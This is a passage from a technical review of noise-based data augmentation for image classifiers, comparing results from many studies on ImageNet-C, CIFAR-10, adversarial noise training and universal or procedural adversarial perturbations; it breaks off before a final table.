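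An accuracy of 6.25% can come from random guessing or, when all 16 categories are equally common, from always giving the same answer, such as "bottle". Networks may repeat one answer because strong noise makes the intermediate features of different pictures nearly identical, partly because ReLUs give the noise a positive average. At some of the higher noise strengths, the networks became more confident again.

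Training on noise removed this bias. Networks trained on uniform or salt-and-pepper noise spread their predictions almost evenly over the categories when tested on the same noise, even when the noise was strong enough that they were often wrong.

### Noise and blur

Dodge and Karam tested specialisation with less extreme distortions and networks that already recognised objects. Besides their copies of VGG16 retrained with noise or with blur, they retrained one with both, again leaving half of the images clean. These are the average accuracies over all test strengths for 50 ImageNet classes and for 67 kinds of indoor scene:

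| Retrained on | Noise, ImageNet | Blur, ImageNet | Noise, scenes | Blur, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 52% | 28% | 20% | 14% |
| Clean and noisy | 77% | 30% | 49% | 17% |
| Clean and blurred | 49% | 67% | 22% | 35% |
| Clean, noisy and blurred | 77% | 63% | 46% | 35% |

Training on one distortion barely changed accuracy on the other, mostly raising it by 2 or 3 percentage points and in one case lowering it by 3. The networks had specialised in the sense that their gains did not carry over, but they had hardly got worse at anything.

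Dodge and Karam's network trained on both distortions matched or came within 4 points of each specialist in all four columns. This result doesn't support their claim that networks can adapt to one type of distortion but not to several at once. Their proposed alternative combines three networks, with a small extra network that sets how much each one contributes. It raised average accuracy on the ImageNet classes from 70% to 73%, but it needs three times as many weights.

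In another experiment, each distortion had its own early layers, while all distortions shared later layers trained only on clean images. On a set of 101 object categories, average accuracy over noise and blur was 55% with two separate convolutional layers, 66% with four, 73% with seven and 76% with ten. Three entirely separate networks also reached 76%. So the last few layers didn't need training on distorted images, provided the earlier ones had learned to produce usable features.

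*Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses* (Jang, McCormack and Tong, 2021) found a similar pattern in a VGG-19 retrained with noise. Its first layer hardly changed, and its features were clearly more stable than the standard network's only from about the fourth convolutional layer onward. Retraining also changed the later convolutional layers, which could not change in Dodge and Karam's shared networks.

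### Specialising in a noise strength

A network can also specialise in one strength of the same noise. Purdue University's *Training one deep neural network for all noise levels* reports that engineers have long seen image-denoising networks perform well only at the noise level they trained on.

Niblick and Kak (2020), in *Homography Estimation with Convolutional Neural Networks Under Conditions of Variance*, measured the effect on a task other than classification. Their network receives two patches of 128×128 pixels, one of them a warped version of the other, and estimates how far each corner has moved. They trained it on clean images, then for 30 passes on images with weak Gaussian noise, then for 30 on stronger noise and 30 on stronger noise still, and tested it after each stage. This is the median error in pixels, with noise strengths converted to the 0-to-1 scale:

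| Latest training stage | Clean | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.15 | σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.0 | 13.6 | 21.7 | 28.5 |
| σ = 0.05 | 10.1 | 4.2 | 20.9 | 26.4 |
| σ = 0.15 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 20.2 |
| σ = 0.25 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 5.7 |

Training with noise at σ = 0.05 fixed the accuracy loss at that strength but barely helped at σ = 0.15. It also left the network less accurate on clean images than on noisy ones, as if it had come to depend on the noise. Niblick and Kak describe this as a "Goldilocks Zone", a range of noise strengths in which a network works best.

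Training on weak noise gave little protection against strong noise, but the network that finished on the strongest noise was about equally accurate at every strength. That network had also trained on all the weaker strengths, and for longer, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on strong noise alone would have been enough.

Jang and colleagues saw some of the same pattern in classification. They retrained VGG-19 on 16 categories, using one noise strength at a time. Stronger training noise helped the network tolerate more noise but lowered its accuracy on clean images. Mixing clean images into the training largely prevented this drop. The gain was greatest when the picture made up only a fifth of the noisy mixture. When it made up a tenth, the task became too hard and the network learned less.

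Rodner and colleagues retrained AlexNet on bird photographs while randomly setting 10% of the input values to zero. The network became much more accurate on very noisy images but less accurate on clean ones. They concluded that training images should have the same noise level as test images, and that adding noise in training is worthwhile only if the test images are very noisy.

The advice to match noise levels is sound if the level is known in advance. But the evidence against noise training comes from a single, fairly strong noise setting. Blacking out 10% of the values in a mid-grey image moves it about as far, in Euclidean distance, as adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.16. The noise was also present throughout training, with no clean images mixed in. Weaker noise or a mixture with clean images might have reduced accuracy less.

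*Data Augmentation in Training CNNs* (Akbiyik, 2019) examined milder noise more systematically. It used two sets of ImageNet pictures with ten classes each, one made up entirely of dog breeds. For each set, Akbiyik trained one small ResNet on clean images and 25 on disturbed images, one for each combination of five disturbances and five strengths, then tested them on the different disturbances and strengths. The disturbances were Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise, shot noise, speckle noise (which multiplies each pixel value by a random factor near 1) and black squares that hide part of the picture. Akbiyik chose the strengths so that the different disturbances reduced a standard measure of visual similarity by the same amount.

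Networks did best at the noise strength they had trained on, but the advantage was small for mild noise (σ up to about 0.09 for Gaussian noise). Training strength made a large difference only at the strongest setting, σ ≈ 0.18.

Gaussian, speckle and shot noise were also nearly interchangeable in training, but none of them prepared a network well for salt-and-pepper noise. This fits the penalty for weak noise described earlier, which is similar for the first three noises and doesn't apply to the large changes in pixel values that salt-and-pepper noise makes.

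Each test set had only 500 images, so a measured accuracy can easily be off by two percentage points. The results do show that salt-and-pepper noise differs from the rest, but they are too imprecise to rank similar noises, so the evidence for Akbiyik's preference for speckle over Gaussian noise is weak.

### Matched training under extreme noise

When training and test noise match, a network can classify very noisy images successfully. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, trained ResNet-50s from scratch to tell which of four image generators had made a picture. All four generators had received the same prompts, so a picture's subject did not reveal which one had made it. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

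The network made no test-set errors on unaltered pictures. Peng and colleagues then blended the pictures with Gaussian noise and trained a new network at each noise strength. Accuracy was 99.91% with a noise weight of 0.4 and still 97.99% with a weight of 0.8, when the picture's weight was only 0.2.

This result is impressive, but recognising a generator is easier under noise than recognising an object. The generators differ in texture and colour across the whole picture, so a network can combine evidence from about 50,000 pixels, and much of the independent noise cancels out. When Peng and colleagues shrank the pictures to 2×2 pixels, a network trained on them was still right 84.74% of the time.

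The experiment also tests only half of the claim about training. It shows that ResNet-50 can learn to use what is left of a picture under severe noise. Peng and colleagues did not test the networks on a different noise, so the experiment does not show whether the networks depended on having seen the same noise in training.

### How much the 2018 result depends on its design

The noise in the experiment by Geirhos and colleagues was very strong. Even the mildest salt-and-pepper setting, which altered 10% of pixels, has a standard deviation of about 0.16. At 30% contrast, that is equivalent to 0.53 on a full-contrast picture, well above the 0.38 of ImageNet-C's highest severity. Three of the seven uniform noise strengths also exceed that level. The near-chance results therefore don't show what happens under mild noise, where Akbiyik found several types of noise interchangeable.

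Low contrast may also have encouraged specialisation. Because all clean pixel values lay between 0.35 and 0.65, the network trained on salt-and-pepper noise could identify every damaged pixel by its value alone. In a full-contrast photograph, some black and white pixels are part of the original image, so that shortcut would be less reliable.

Training from scratch could also matter. The specialised networks learned what a dog or a car looks like almost entirely from distorted pictures, and from far fewer pictures than a standard ImageNet network uses. Jang and colleagues instead took a VGG-19 already trained on ImageNet and retrained it on a mixture of clean images and images with strong Gaussian noise. The retrained network did much better than the standard one on salt-and-pepper noise made by the method of Geirhos and colleagues.

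This shows that strong training noise doesn't always prevent carry-over. The reason for the different outcome is unclear because several things changed at once. Jang and colleagues used Gaussian instead of uniform noise. The usual VGG-19 also has no batch normalisation, whose stored statistics may have contributed to ResNet-50's failure.

Pretraining didn't remove specialisation altogether. Jang and colleagues also used structured noise, which has the same balance of coarse and fine detail as a photograph but is made of randomly shifted waves. Training on either Gaussian or structured noise didn't help with the other. A network trained on both tolerated both, and it could recognise objects under more noise than any of the 20 people tested.

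The small number of classes, by contrast, makes the 2018 failure more convincing. Telling a car from a cat requires less detail than telling two breeds of dog apart, so if training on one noise had helped even modestly with another, accuracy should have been well above 6.25%.

A more serious gap is that Geirhos and colleagues didn't search for the strength of training noise that helps most with other noises. They drew strengths evenly from the test range, which included noise that hides almost the whole picture. This is a fair way to train a network to handle one noise across that range, but it may work poorly for other noises. Rusak and colleagues later tuned the strength of Gaussian training noise and found that training with it improved accuracy on other corruptions.

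The 2018 experiment still shows that a network can learn to classify images well under one very strong noise yet do very badly under another that people find similar, and that adding more types of distortion to the training images doesn't reliably fix this. Geirhos and colleagues go further, concluding that training on distorted images cannot overcome the problem because nobody can train on every possible distortion. Their argument holds only if training on some distortions generally gives almost no benefit on others, and they tested this only for very strong noise, at low contrast and with networks trained from scratch.

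## When training on one noise helps against others

In 2020, Rusak and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, the design Geirhos and colleagues had used, on one kind of noise and tested it on milder corruptions. Its accuracy rose on most of them, including many absent from its training. It improved greatly on other kinds of noise and modestly on most blurs and weather effects, but fell slightly on fog.

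### Gaussian noise at a tuned strength

Rusak and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on clean ImageNet images and trained copies of it further, adding noise to half of the images in each batch. They used Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 for one copy. For another, they used speckle noise, which is not among the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C.

Gaussian noise training raised average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 49.4%, and speckle noise training raised it to 46.4%. Since Gaussian noise is itself part of the test, the fairer figure for the first network is its accuracy on the 12 corruptions that are not noise, which rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Its accuracy on clean images hardly changed (75.9%, compared with 76.1% before). These are the accuracies for each corruption, averaged over the five severities:

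| Corruption | Standard ResNet-50 | Trained on speckle noise | Trained on Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29% | 55% | 58% |
| Shot noise | 27% | 58% | 59% |
| Impulse noise | 24% | 49% | 57% |
| Defocus blur | 39% | 43% | 47% |
| Glass blur | 27% | 32% | 38% |
| Motion blur | 39% | 40% | 43% |
| Zoom blur | 36% | 36% | 42% |
| Snow | 33% | 34% | 35% |
| Frost | 38% | 41% | 44% |
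| Fog | 46% | 46% | 44% |
| Brightness | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Contrast | 39% | 41% | 39% |
| Elastic distortion | 45% | 47% | 50% |
| Pixelation | 45% | 49% | 55% |
| JPEG compression | 53% | 58% | 62% |

The speckle column is the clearest evidence that training on one noise helps against others. The network trained on speckle noise had not trained on any of the three noises in the test, yet its accuracy on each of them roughly doubled. On the other 12 corruptions, it gained only about 2 points on average.

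Training on Gaussian noise also helped equally against uniform noise. The median length of noise at which the network failed rose from 39.0 to 74.8 for Gaussian noise and from 39.1 to 74.9 for uniform noise. This result is consistent with the weak-noise penalty, which is the same for two noises with the same covariance matrix, although noise of this length is no longer weak.

The strength of the training noise mattered a lot. The best value was about σ = 0.5, above the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C (σ = 0.38). Rusak and colleagues also trained a network on the five strengths that ImageNet-C uses. It was more accurate than the σ = 0.5 network on Gaussian noise (67% against 58%) but less accurate on corruptions other than noise (45.2% against 47.1%). The two networks' overall averages were almost equal.

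### From Gaussian noise to other noises

Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis (2021), in *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, found even more complete carry-over on small images. They drew a new σ for each training image, anywhere from 0 to 0.2 for CIFAR-10, and added a consistency loss, which penalises the network for giving different answers to the clean and noisy versions of an image. The total loss is

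L(x, y) + λ D(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)),

where L is the usual classification loss on the clean image x with label y, p(x) is the list of class probabilities, and λ sets the weight of the second term. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over classes of p(x) log(p(x)/p(x + δ)). It is zero when the noise leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

They compared this with standard training and with ordinary noise training, which applies the classification loss directly to the noisy images. The network was a ResNet-18:

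| CIFAR-10 test images | Standard | Gaussian noise, ordinary loss | Gaussian noise, consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.3% | 91.6% | 93.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 48.1% | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Impulse noise | 57.1% | 89.1% | 89.4% |
| Shot noise | 60.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Speckle noise | 63.6% | 90.4% | 91.7% |

Accuracy on the three unfamiliar noises ended up within 2 points of accuracy on Gaussian noise. The pattern was the same on Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of 64×64 images, where average accuracy rose from 24.5% to 39.5% on the unfamiliar noises and from 22.0% to 39.9% on Gaussian noise.

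The consistency loss mostly helped on clean images. For weak noise, Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis show that the average of D is about (σ²/2) tr(G), where G is the Fisher information matrix, a measure of how quickly the class probabilities change with the pixel values. With two classes, tr(G) equals p(1 − p)‖g‖², so this is the same penalty that ordinary noise training produces with the cross-entropy loss. But the consistency loss multiplies the penalty by λ = 0.2, which may be why the network kept more of its clean accuracy.

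The result for impulse noise is hard to reconcile with Akbiyik's finding that networks trained on Gaussian, shot or speckle noise all did poorly on salt-and-pepper noise. Akbiyik's tests were much smaller, so the newer results deserve more weight, but they don't explain why Akbiyik's networks failed.

### Why the 2018 networks failed

The experiments by Geirhos and colleagues and by Rusak and colleagues used the same network design but differed in almost everything else:

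| | Geirhos and colleagues | Rusak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | Network trained on clean ImageNet |
| Training images without noise | About one in eight | One in two |
| Contrast of noisy test images | 30%, greyscale | Full, colour |
| Strongest noise in the test | Uniform, ±0.9; salt-and-pepper, 95% of pixels | Gaussian, σ = 0.38 |
| Result reported | Accuracy on one unfamiliar noise | Average over 12 or 15 corruptions |

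Rusak and colleagues point to the severity of the noise, which is probably the main reason. A network can do well under milder noise with a roughly correct rule, but very strong noise requires a rule fitted to its exact distribution.

The training set doesn't need a high share of clean images for training on one noise to help against others. The ResNet-18 with the ordinary loss was trained only on noisy images, some with very faint noise, and its accuracy on impulse noise still rose by 32 points.

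Training from scratch seems to reduce the benefit without removing it. Rusak and colleagues got worse results when they trained their ResNet-50 this way. They also compared their method with that of Ford and colleagues, who trained an InceptionV3 from scratch with Gaussian noise on every image. On the 12 corruptions that are not noise, Ford's network gained an average of 4.0 points over one trained without noise, while a pretrained InceptionV3 gained 4.9 with Rusak's method. On the three noises, Ford's network gained 3.7 points and the pretrained one gained 19.7. Rusak and colleagues describe the carry-over in Ford's network as very weak, but outside the noise category it was nearly as large as their own.

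The starting point may matter more under very strong noise, since the pretrained VGG-19 of Jang and colleagues did improve on salt-and-pepper noise.

The two results also look further apart than they are because they are measured differently. An average gain of 4.8 points is a success on a benchmark where the standard network already scores 42.3%. The same gain over chance accuracy of 6.25% on a single noise would look like a failure, because the network would still score only 11%. The 2018 networks scored about that on the one noise left out of their training.

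*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, by Yin and colleagues, includes a milder version of that leave-one-out experiment. For each of 13 corruptions, they trained a CIFAR-10 network on the other 12 at the same severity and tested it on the missing one. Accuracy was higher than with standard training in 12 of the 13 cases, rising from 54% to 90% on impulse noise and from 57% to 85% on glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels. It fell only on brightness, by about 1 point. Each network had trained on corruptions similar to the missing one, such as other noises or blurs, but the 2018 networks had also trained on one of the two noises when they failed on the other.

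None of these comparisons changes severity alone, so they can't show how much of the 2018 failure is due to severity. They do show that a network can learn something about noises missing from its training data.

### Fine detail, fog and contrast

Training on noise improves accuracy on some corruptions and lowers it on others, and Yin and colleagues explain much of this pattern with Fourier analysis. Any image is a sum of waves, or striped patterns, that run in different directions and range from broad to very fine. Yin and colleagues subtracted each clean image from its corrupted version and measured the strength of each wave in the difference. Many blurs mainly affect the fine waves, which is also where noise is strongest relative to a photograph. Fog and reduced contrast mainly change the broad waves.

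They then added one wave at a time to the test images, always with the same L2 norm, and recorded the error rate. A standard CIFAR-10 network was very sensitive to all but the broadest waves. A network trained on Gaussian noise was much less sensitive to fine waves but slightly more sensitive to the broadest. When they added random noise containing only the broadest waves, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one.

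To check that reliance on fine detail was responsible, Yin and colleagues trained another network with a low-pass filter in front of it, which removes fine detail from every image. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Test images | Standard | Trained on Gaussian noise | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 74.5% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 83.1% | 60.0% |
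| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 87.7% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 91.6% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 81.9% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 69.2% |

The filter alone reproduces the gains on glass blur and pixelation and about half of the losses on fog and contrast. But it reproduces only a small part of the gain on noise, so noise training must do more than make a network ignore fine detail.

The rest of the accuracy lost on fog and contrast may come from the negative biases that Bricken and colleagues found in noise-trained networks. Every pattern is faint in fog or at low contrast, so units with these biases might stay off when they should respond. This is a guess, but it would explain why the noise-trained network lost more accuracy than the filtered one.

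The choice of score can hide or exaggerate this trade-off. Noise training raised average accuracy over all the corruptions from 77% to 83%, but the mean corruption error, measured relative to the standard network, fell only from 100% to 98%. The standard network's error rate on fog was only 10%, so the noise-trained network's 28% counted as nearly triple the error.

Frequency alone can't explain when training on one noise helps against another corruption. Yin and colleagues made a random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency and trained a network on it. The network became less sensitive to broad waves, as intended, but its accuracy on the densest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than broad patterns, because photographs have most of their energy there. *Improving robustness against common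 corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) likewise describes robustness to fog and contrast as less straightforward to achieve than robustness to noise. The random noise also lacks an important effect of real fog, which lightens a scene and lowers its contrast.

The same analysis may explain why Jang and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise didn't help against structured noise, or the reverse. Learning to rely less on fine detail helps little against their structured noise, because much of that noise is in the broad patterns.

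How much accuracy a network loses on fog also depends on the training method. When Yin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with noise on every image (σ up to 0.4), accuracy fell from 57% to 47% on fog and from 44% to 36% on contrast. Rusak and colleagues left half of the training images clean, and their network lost 2 points on fog and none on contrast. The clean images probably helped the network keep using fine detail, but the tests also differed, because Rusak and colleagues used the compressed ImageNet-C files and Yin and colleagues applied the corruptions without compression.

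### Noise in patches and training without noise

Patch Gaussian, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues' method of adding noise to only a square of each image, also helps on ImageNet-C. For a ResNet-50, Gaussian noise over the whole image lowered the mean corruption error from 75.3% to 73.9%, and noise in patches lowered it to 71.4%. When the three noise corruptions are excluded, whole-image noise lowered the error from 76.3% to 75.4%, and patches lowered it to 73.6%. Patches helped the much deeper ResNet-200 more, lowering its error across all corruptions from 67.5% to 60.4%.

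In the comparison by Rusak and colleagues, Patch Gaussian raised accuracy on fog from 46% to 54%, so training on noise doesn't have to lower accuracy on fog. But its average accuracy over the 12 non-noise corruptions was 43.7%, compared with 47.1% for their own network, which was trained on noise over the whole image. Choosing σ well and including clean images mattered more than confining the noise to a patch.

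Training without added noise can also improve accuracy on noisy images. AugMix, introduced by Hendrycks and colleagues in 2019, applies random chains of operations such as rotating, shifting and reducing the number of brightness levels. It blends the results into one image and uses a consistency loss to keep the network's predictions stable. None of the operations adds random noise, yet Rusak and colleagues measured an increase in accuracy from 29% to 41% on Gaussian noise and from 24% to 38% on impulse noise. AugMix scored 48.3% on all of ImageNet-C, slightly less than Gaussian noise training, but its 50.4% on the corruptions other than noise was 3.3 points higher than Gaussian noise training achieved.

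The noise method and AugMix complement each other. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis trained a DenseNet-121, another convolutional design, on CIFAR-10. Its average accuracy over all corruptions except Gaussian noise was 75.2% with standard training, 85.1% with their noise method, 87.9% with AugMix and 90.0% with both. They think AugMix mostly teaches a network to cope with changes in broad patterns, while noise helps it cope with changes in fine ones. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) supports this view. Adding waves of many frequencies to AugMix's operations greatly reduced a CIFAR-10 network's sensitivity across the whole frequency range.

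### Overlap between training and test

A network may do well on a new corruption because it has become more robust in general, or because the corruption resembles something in its training images. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tried to measure how much that resemblance matters.

They describe each image operation t, whether a training augmentation or a test corruption, by its average effect on the features of a standard network:

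f(t) = average over images x of [h(t(x)) − h(x)],

where h(x) is the output of the network's last hidden layer. Two operations are similar if their values of f are close together. To compare a training method with a test corruption, Mintun and colleagues draw 100,000 random augmentations a from the method and find the one closest to the average of the corruption c:

minimal sample distance = min over a of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖.

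They use the closest augmentation instead of the average one because a few relevant examples are often enough. When they trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, the error on impulse noise stayed low unless almost none of the training images contained impulse noise.

Mintun and colleagues then trained CIFAR-10 networks on all 512 combinations of nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 test corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks trained on images more like the corrupted test images generally made fewer errors. Some of the similarities are not obvious. Solarising, which inverts pixel values above a threshold, is close to impulse noise because both put bright pixels where they don't belong. Overlaid shifted copies of an image resemble motion blur, and Patch Gaussian is close to both noise and glass blur. Banning only the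 exact test corruptions from training therefore still leaves a lot of overlap between training and test images.

This could explain much of the benefit that training on Gaussian noise brings against corruptions that are not noise. In Rusak and colleagues' results, about half of the total gain on those 12 corruptions comes from glass blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, all of which disturb an image at the scale of a few pixels. But the network also gained 8 points on defocus blur and 6 on frost, which look much less like noise.

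For a stricter test, Mintun and colleagues made 30 new corruptions and selected the ten least similar to ImageNet-C, with severities adjusted so that a standard network found both sets equally hard. They called the new set ImageNet-C̄ (with a bar over the C). These are the error rates of ResNet-50s:

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
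| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |

On the new test, Patch Gaussian's advantage over standard training shrank from 8.8 points to 1.1. Most of what remained came from one new corruption, a kind of noise that scatters dark pixels over the image. AugMix's advantage fell less, from 8.9 points to 5.3, presumably because its wider range of operations is more likely to include something similar to a new corruption. Five robust models that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop, so the new test isn't simply harder.

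The measure places the scattered dark pixels far from impulse noise, although they are the same kind of damage, and it poorly predicts errors on images with changed brightness. The similarity it detects is also a legitimate reason for the benefit of training to carry over, since a network that handles shot noise after training on speckle noise has learned something useful about noise. But the test gives good reason to expect noise training to help little against corruptions that don't resemble noise.

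### Results from 2025 and 2026

Strong training noise can hide an object completely, but the usual label still assigns the object's class with full certainty. In *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025) therefore lowered the label's certainty as the noise grew stronger, based on how well people recognise noisy images. Networks trained this way with Gaussian noise or Patch Gaussian generally did better than those trained with the usual labels. The method did not reliably help with TrivialAugment, which applies one of 14 operations to each image. Adjusting the labels seems worthwhile mainly when one kind of disturbance dominates the training images.

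In 2026, Yang and colleagues published a method that uses noise to select a network's filters, without training on it directly. During the first five passes through the training set, they compare the filters' outputs on clean images and on copies with altered contrast and added noise. They build the network's first stage from the most stable filters, freeze it, and train the later layers as usual. This raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.7%, a smaller gain than Rusak and colleagues got from noise training.

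The altered images used to choose the filters don't have to contain noise, but some alterations worked better than others. A ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet-C was 32.9% with standard training, 34.9% with contrast changes and noise, 34.8% with added broad patterns, and 33.2% with random changes of colour and brightness. Results for the main method ranged from 34.2% to 37.6% across eight random seeds, so small differences between these figures mean little.

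With ResNet-50, the gains nevertheless follow the pattern of noise training. Yang and colleagues also applied the method to a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe, which combines longer training with many augmentations. Its corruption error fell from 67.5% to 57.0% on Gaussian noise and from 80.7% to 54.7% on pixelation, but rose from 48.8% to 52.5% on fog and from 64.6% to 67.0% on snow. The error of ConvNeXt-base, a newer convolutional design, instead fell on Gaussian noise, on snow and on fog (from 50.8% to 44.3% on fog), but rose slightly on pixelation, from 58.6% to 60.1%.

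The benefit also shrank on the dissimilar corruptions of ImageNet-C̄. With the older recipe, the method lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error by 4.3 points on ImageNet-C but only 1.2 on ImageNet-C̄. When Yang and colleagues combined the method with AugMix, the error fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-C but rose by 0.6 on ImageNet-C̄. The modern recipe alone lowered the error by 10.2 points on ImageNet-C and 13.3 on ImageNet-C̄.

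## Noise chosen to fool the network, and training against it

The tests so far used noise generated by fixed rules, regardless of the network being tested. Someone who knows the network can choose more harmful noise and then train the network on it. This training greatly improves tolerance of some disturbances, but researchers have disagreed about whether it helps against ordinary ones.

### Learning the most harmful independent noise

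Rusak and colleagues looked for the most harmful noise that changes each pixel independently. They trained a small network, the generator, to produce it. The generator reshapes Gaussian noise with four layers of filters, each covering a single pixel so that neighbouring pixels don't mix. The researchers scaled the result to a set length, added it to an image and measured the classifier's loss, then adjusted the generator's weights to raise that loss. The generator never receives the image, so it can't tailor the noise to a particular picture.

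A standard ResNet-50 failed at a median length of 16.2 with this learned noise and 39.0 with Gaussian noise. These lengths correspond to typical changes of 0.04 and 0.10 per pixel value.

A flat decision boundary responds in much the same way to any zero-mean noise that is independent in every value and has the same σ, but the generator is not limited to such noise. It can move the three colour values of a pixel together, give the noise a non-zero average that tints the whole picture, or concentrate the change in a few pixels. In a mid-grey image, noise of length 16.2 is enough to turn about 350 of the 50,176 pixels fully black or white and leave the rest unchanged.

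Rusak and colleagues then trained the two networks together, which they call adversarial noise training. Each step updates the generator to raise the loss or the classifier to lower it. Half of the images in each batch stay clean, 30% get noise from the current generator, and 20% get noise from earlier versions of it so that the classifier stays robust to that noise too. Without the earlier versions, accuracy on ImageNet-C was about 2 points lower. They also started a new generator three times per pass through the training images, because a generator can end up producing only one kind of noise.

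They fixed the length of the training noise at 135, the average length of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 after clipping. These are the median lengths at which each network failed:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Newly learned noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 39.0 | 39.1 | 15.7 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 74.8 | 74.9 | 31.8 |
| Adversarial noise training | 76.0% | 136.7 | 137.0 | 95.4 |

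For the last column, Rusak and colleagues trained four new noise generators against each finished classifier, so the noise targeted that network's remaining weaknesses. The third network still tolerated more than twice as much of this noise as the standard network did of plain Gaussian noise.

The middle row is surprising because the second network trained on Gaussian noise with a length of about 135 but failed on the same kind of noise at a length of 74.8. It had trained only on clean images and images at full noise strength, and the test gradually lengthens the noise until the first error, so the network may have failed at the strengths in between. Adversarial noise training also used one fixed length, but the noise kept changing shape, which may have prevented such failures.

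Adversarial noise training improved on Gaussian training mainly against independent noise. On the 12 corruptions in ImageNet-C that are not noise, it reached 47.7% accuracy, barely above the 47.1% from Gaussian training. When the researchers gave the generator one layer of 3×3 filters so that it could produce small blotches, accuracy on snow rose to 39%, versus 35% for Gaussian training, but the average over the 12 corruptions was no better.

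Adversarial noise training helped only slightly more than Gaussian training against perturbations computed separately for each image. With adversarial perturbations of length 0.12, accuracy was 41.1% for the standard network, 49.0% after Gaussian training and 50.1% after adversarial noise training. Even the worst independent noise is random, and nearly all of it lies outside the few directions that such an attack uses.

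### One pattern for most images

The generator draws new noise for every image, but Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one fixed pattern that changes a network's answer on most images. They started with a blank pattern and went through 10,000 training images one by one. Whenever the current pattern failed to change the network's answer, they computed the shortest extra step that would change it, added that step to the pattern, and trimmed the pattern back to the permitted size.

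The patterns changed 78% to 94% of the answers that six networks gave on new images, depending on the network. Each pixel value could change by at most 10 on the 0-to-255 scale (0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale), which people can barely see. The patterns also worked on networks they were not computed for. One computed for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of the answers from each of the other five networks.

Patterns of the same length can differ greatly in how often they change a network's answers. On CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, a universal pattern with a length of 7.8 changed 85% of answers, while random vectors of that length changed 10%.

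Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trace this to similarities between the decision boundaries around different images. They computed the direction of the shortest path from each image to the boundary and found that these directions lay largely within a small number of dimensions. If the directions were unrelated, no single pattern could do much better than a random one. Random vectors drawn from the 100 most important dimensions changed 38% of answers, nearly four times as many as vectors drawn from the whole space.

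A rough calculation gives a similar figure. The paper estimates that random noise needs a length of about 20,000 on the 0-to-255 scale, so the boundary is about 51 away at its nearest point. A random vector of length 2,000 (the 7.8 above) within 100 dimensions moves the image by about 200 along any one of them. If the shortest path lies within those dimensions and the boundary is flat, the vector crosses it 40% of the time. The same calculation predicts almost no errors for vectors drawn from the whole space. The experiment found 10%, presumably because some images lie much closer to the boundary than most.

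The universal patterns push many kinds of image towards the same few classes, which lets them exceed the 50% limit that a single flat boundary sets for random vectors. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call these classes dominant labels and suggest that they occupy large regions of image space.

Training on the patterns helped only a little. The researchers retrained VGG-F for five passes, adding one of ten universal patterns to half the images. A new pattern computed for the retrained network still changed 76.2% of its answers, compared with 93.7% before retraining. Repeating the procedure brought no further improvement. Ten patterns cover only a small part of the directions that can cause errors.

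### Harmful textures without knowledge of the network

Computing a universal pattern requires the weights of the network or of a similar one. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018) showed that textures from computer graphics can have a similar effect without those weights. They used Perlin noise and Gabor noise. Perlin noise blends random slopes at the points of a grid into a smooth, cloudy surface, which the researchers turned into wavy bands. Gabor noise scatters copies of one small striped patch over the image. Four numbers, such as the width of the bands, control the look of each texture.

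The limit was 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, or 0.063. For comparison, Co and colleagues also tested random noise that changed every value by exactly +16 or −16. No change within the limit can be longer than that, so the textures had no advantage in size. These are the error rates of Inception v3, which misclassified 22.3% of the unaltered images:

| Noise | Least harmful pattern | Median | Most harmful pattern |
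|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.0% | 27.0% | 27.9% |
| Gabor | 24.7% | 49.1% | 61.8% |
| Perlin | 26.4% | 57.7% | 73.2% |

Random noise added about 5 points to the error rate, and a typical Perlin pattern added about 35. This is clear evidence that the structure of noise can matter more than its size. But the least harmful textures caused no more errors than random noise. For Gabor noise, stripe width made the most difference, and wider stripes tended to cause more errors.

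The effect also carries from one network to another. One Perlin pattern gave these error rates:

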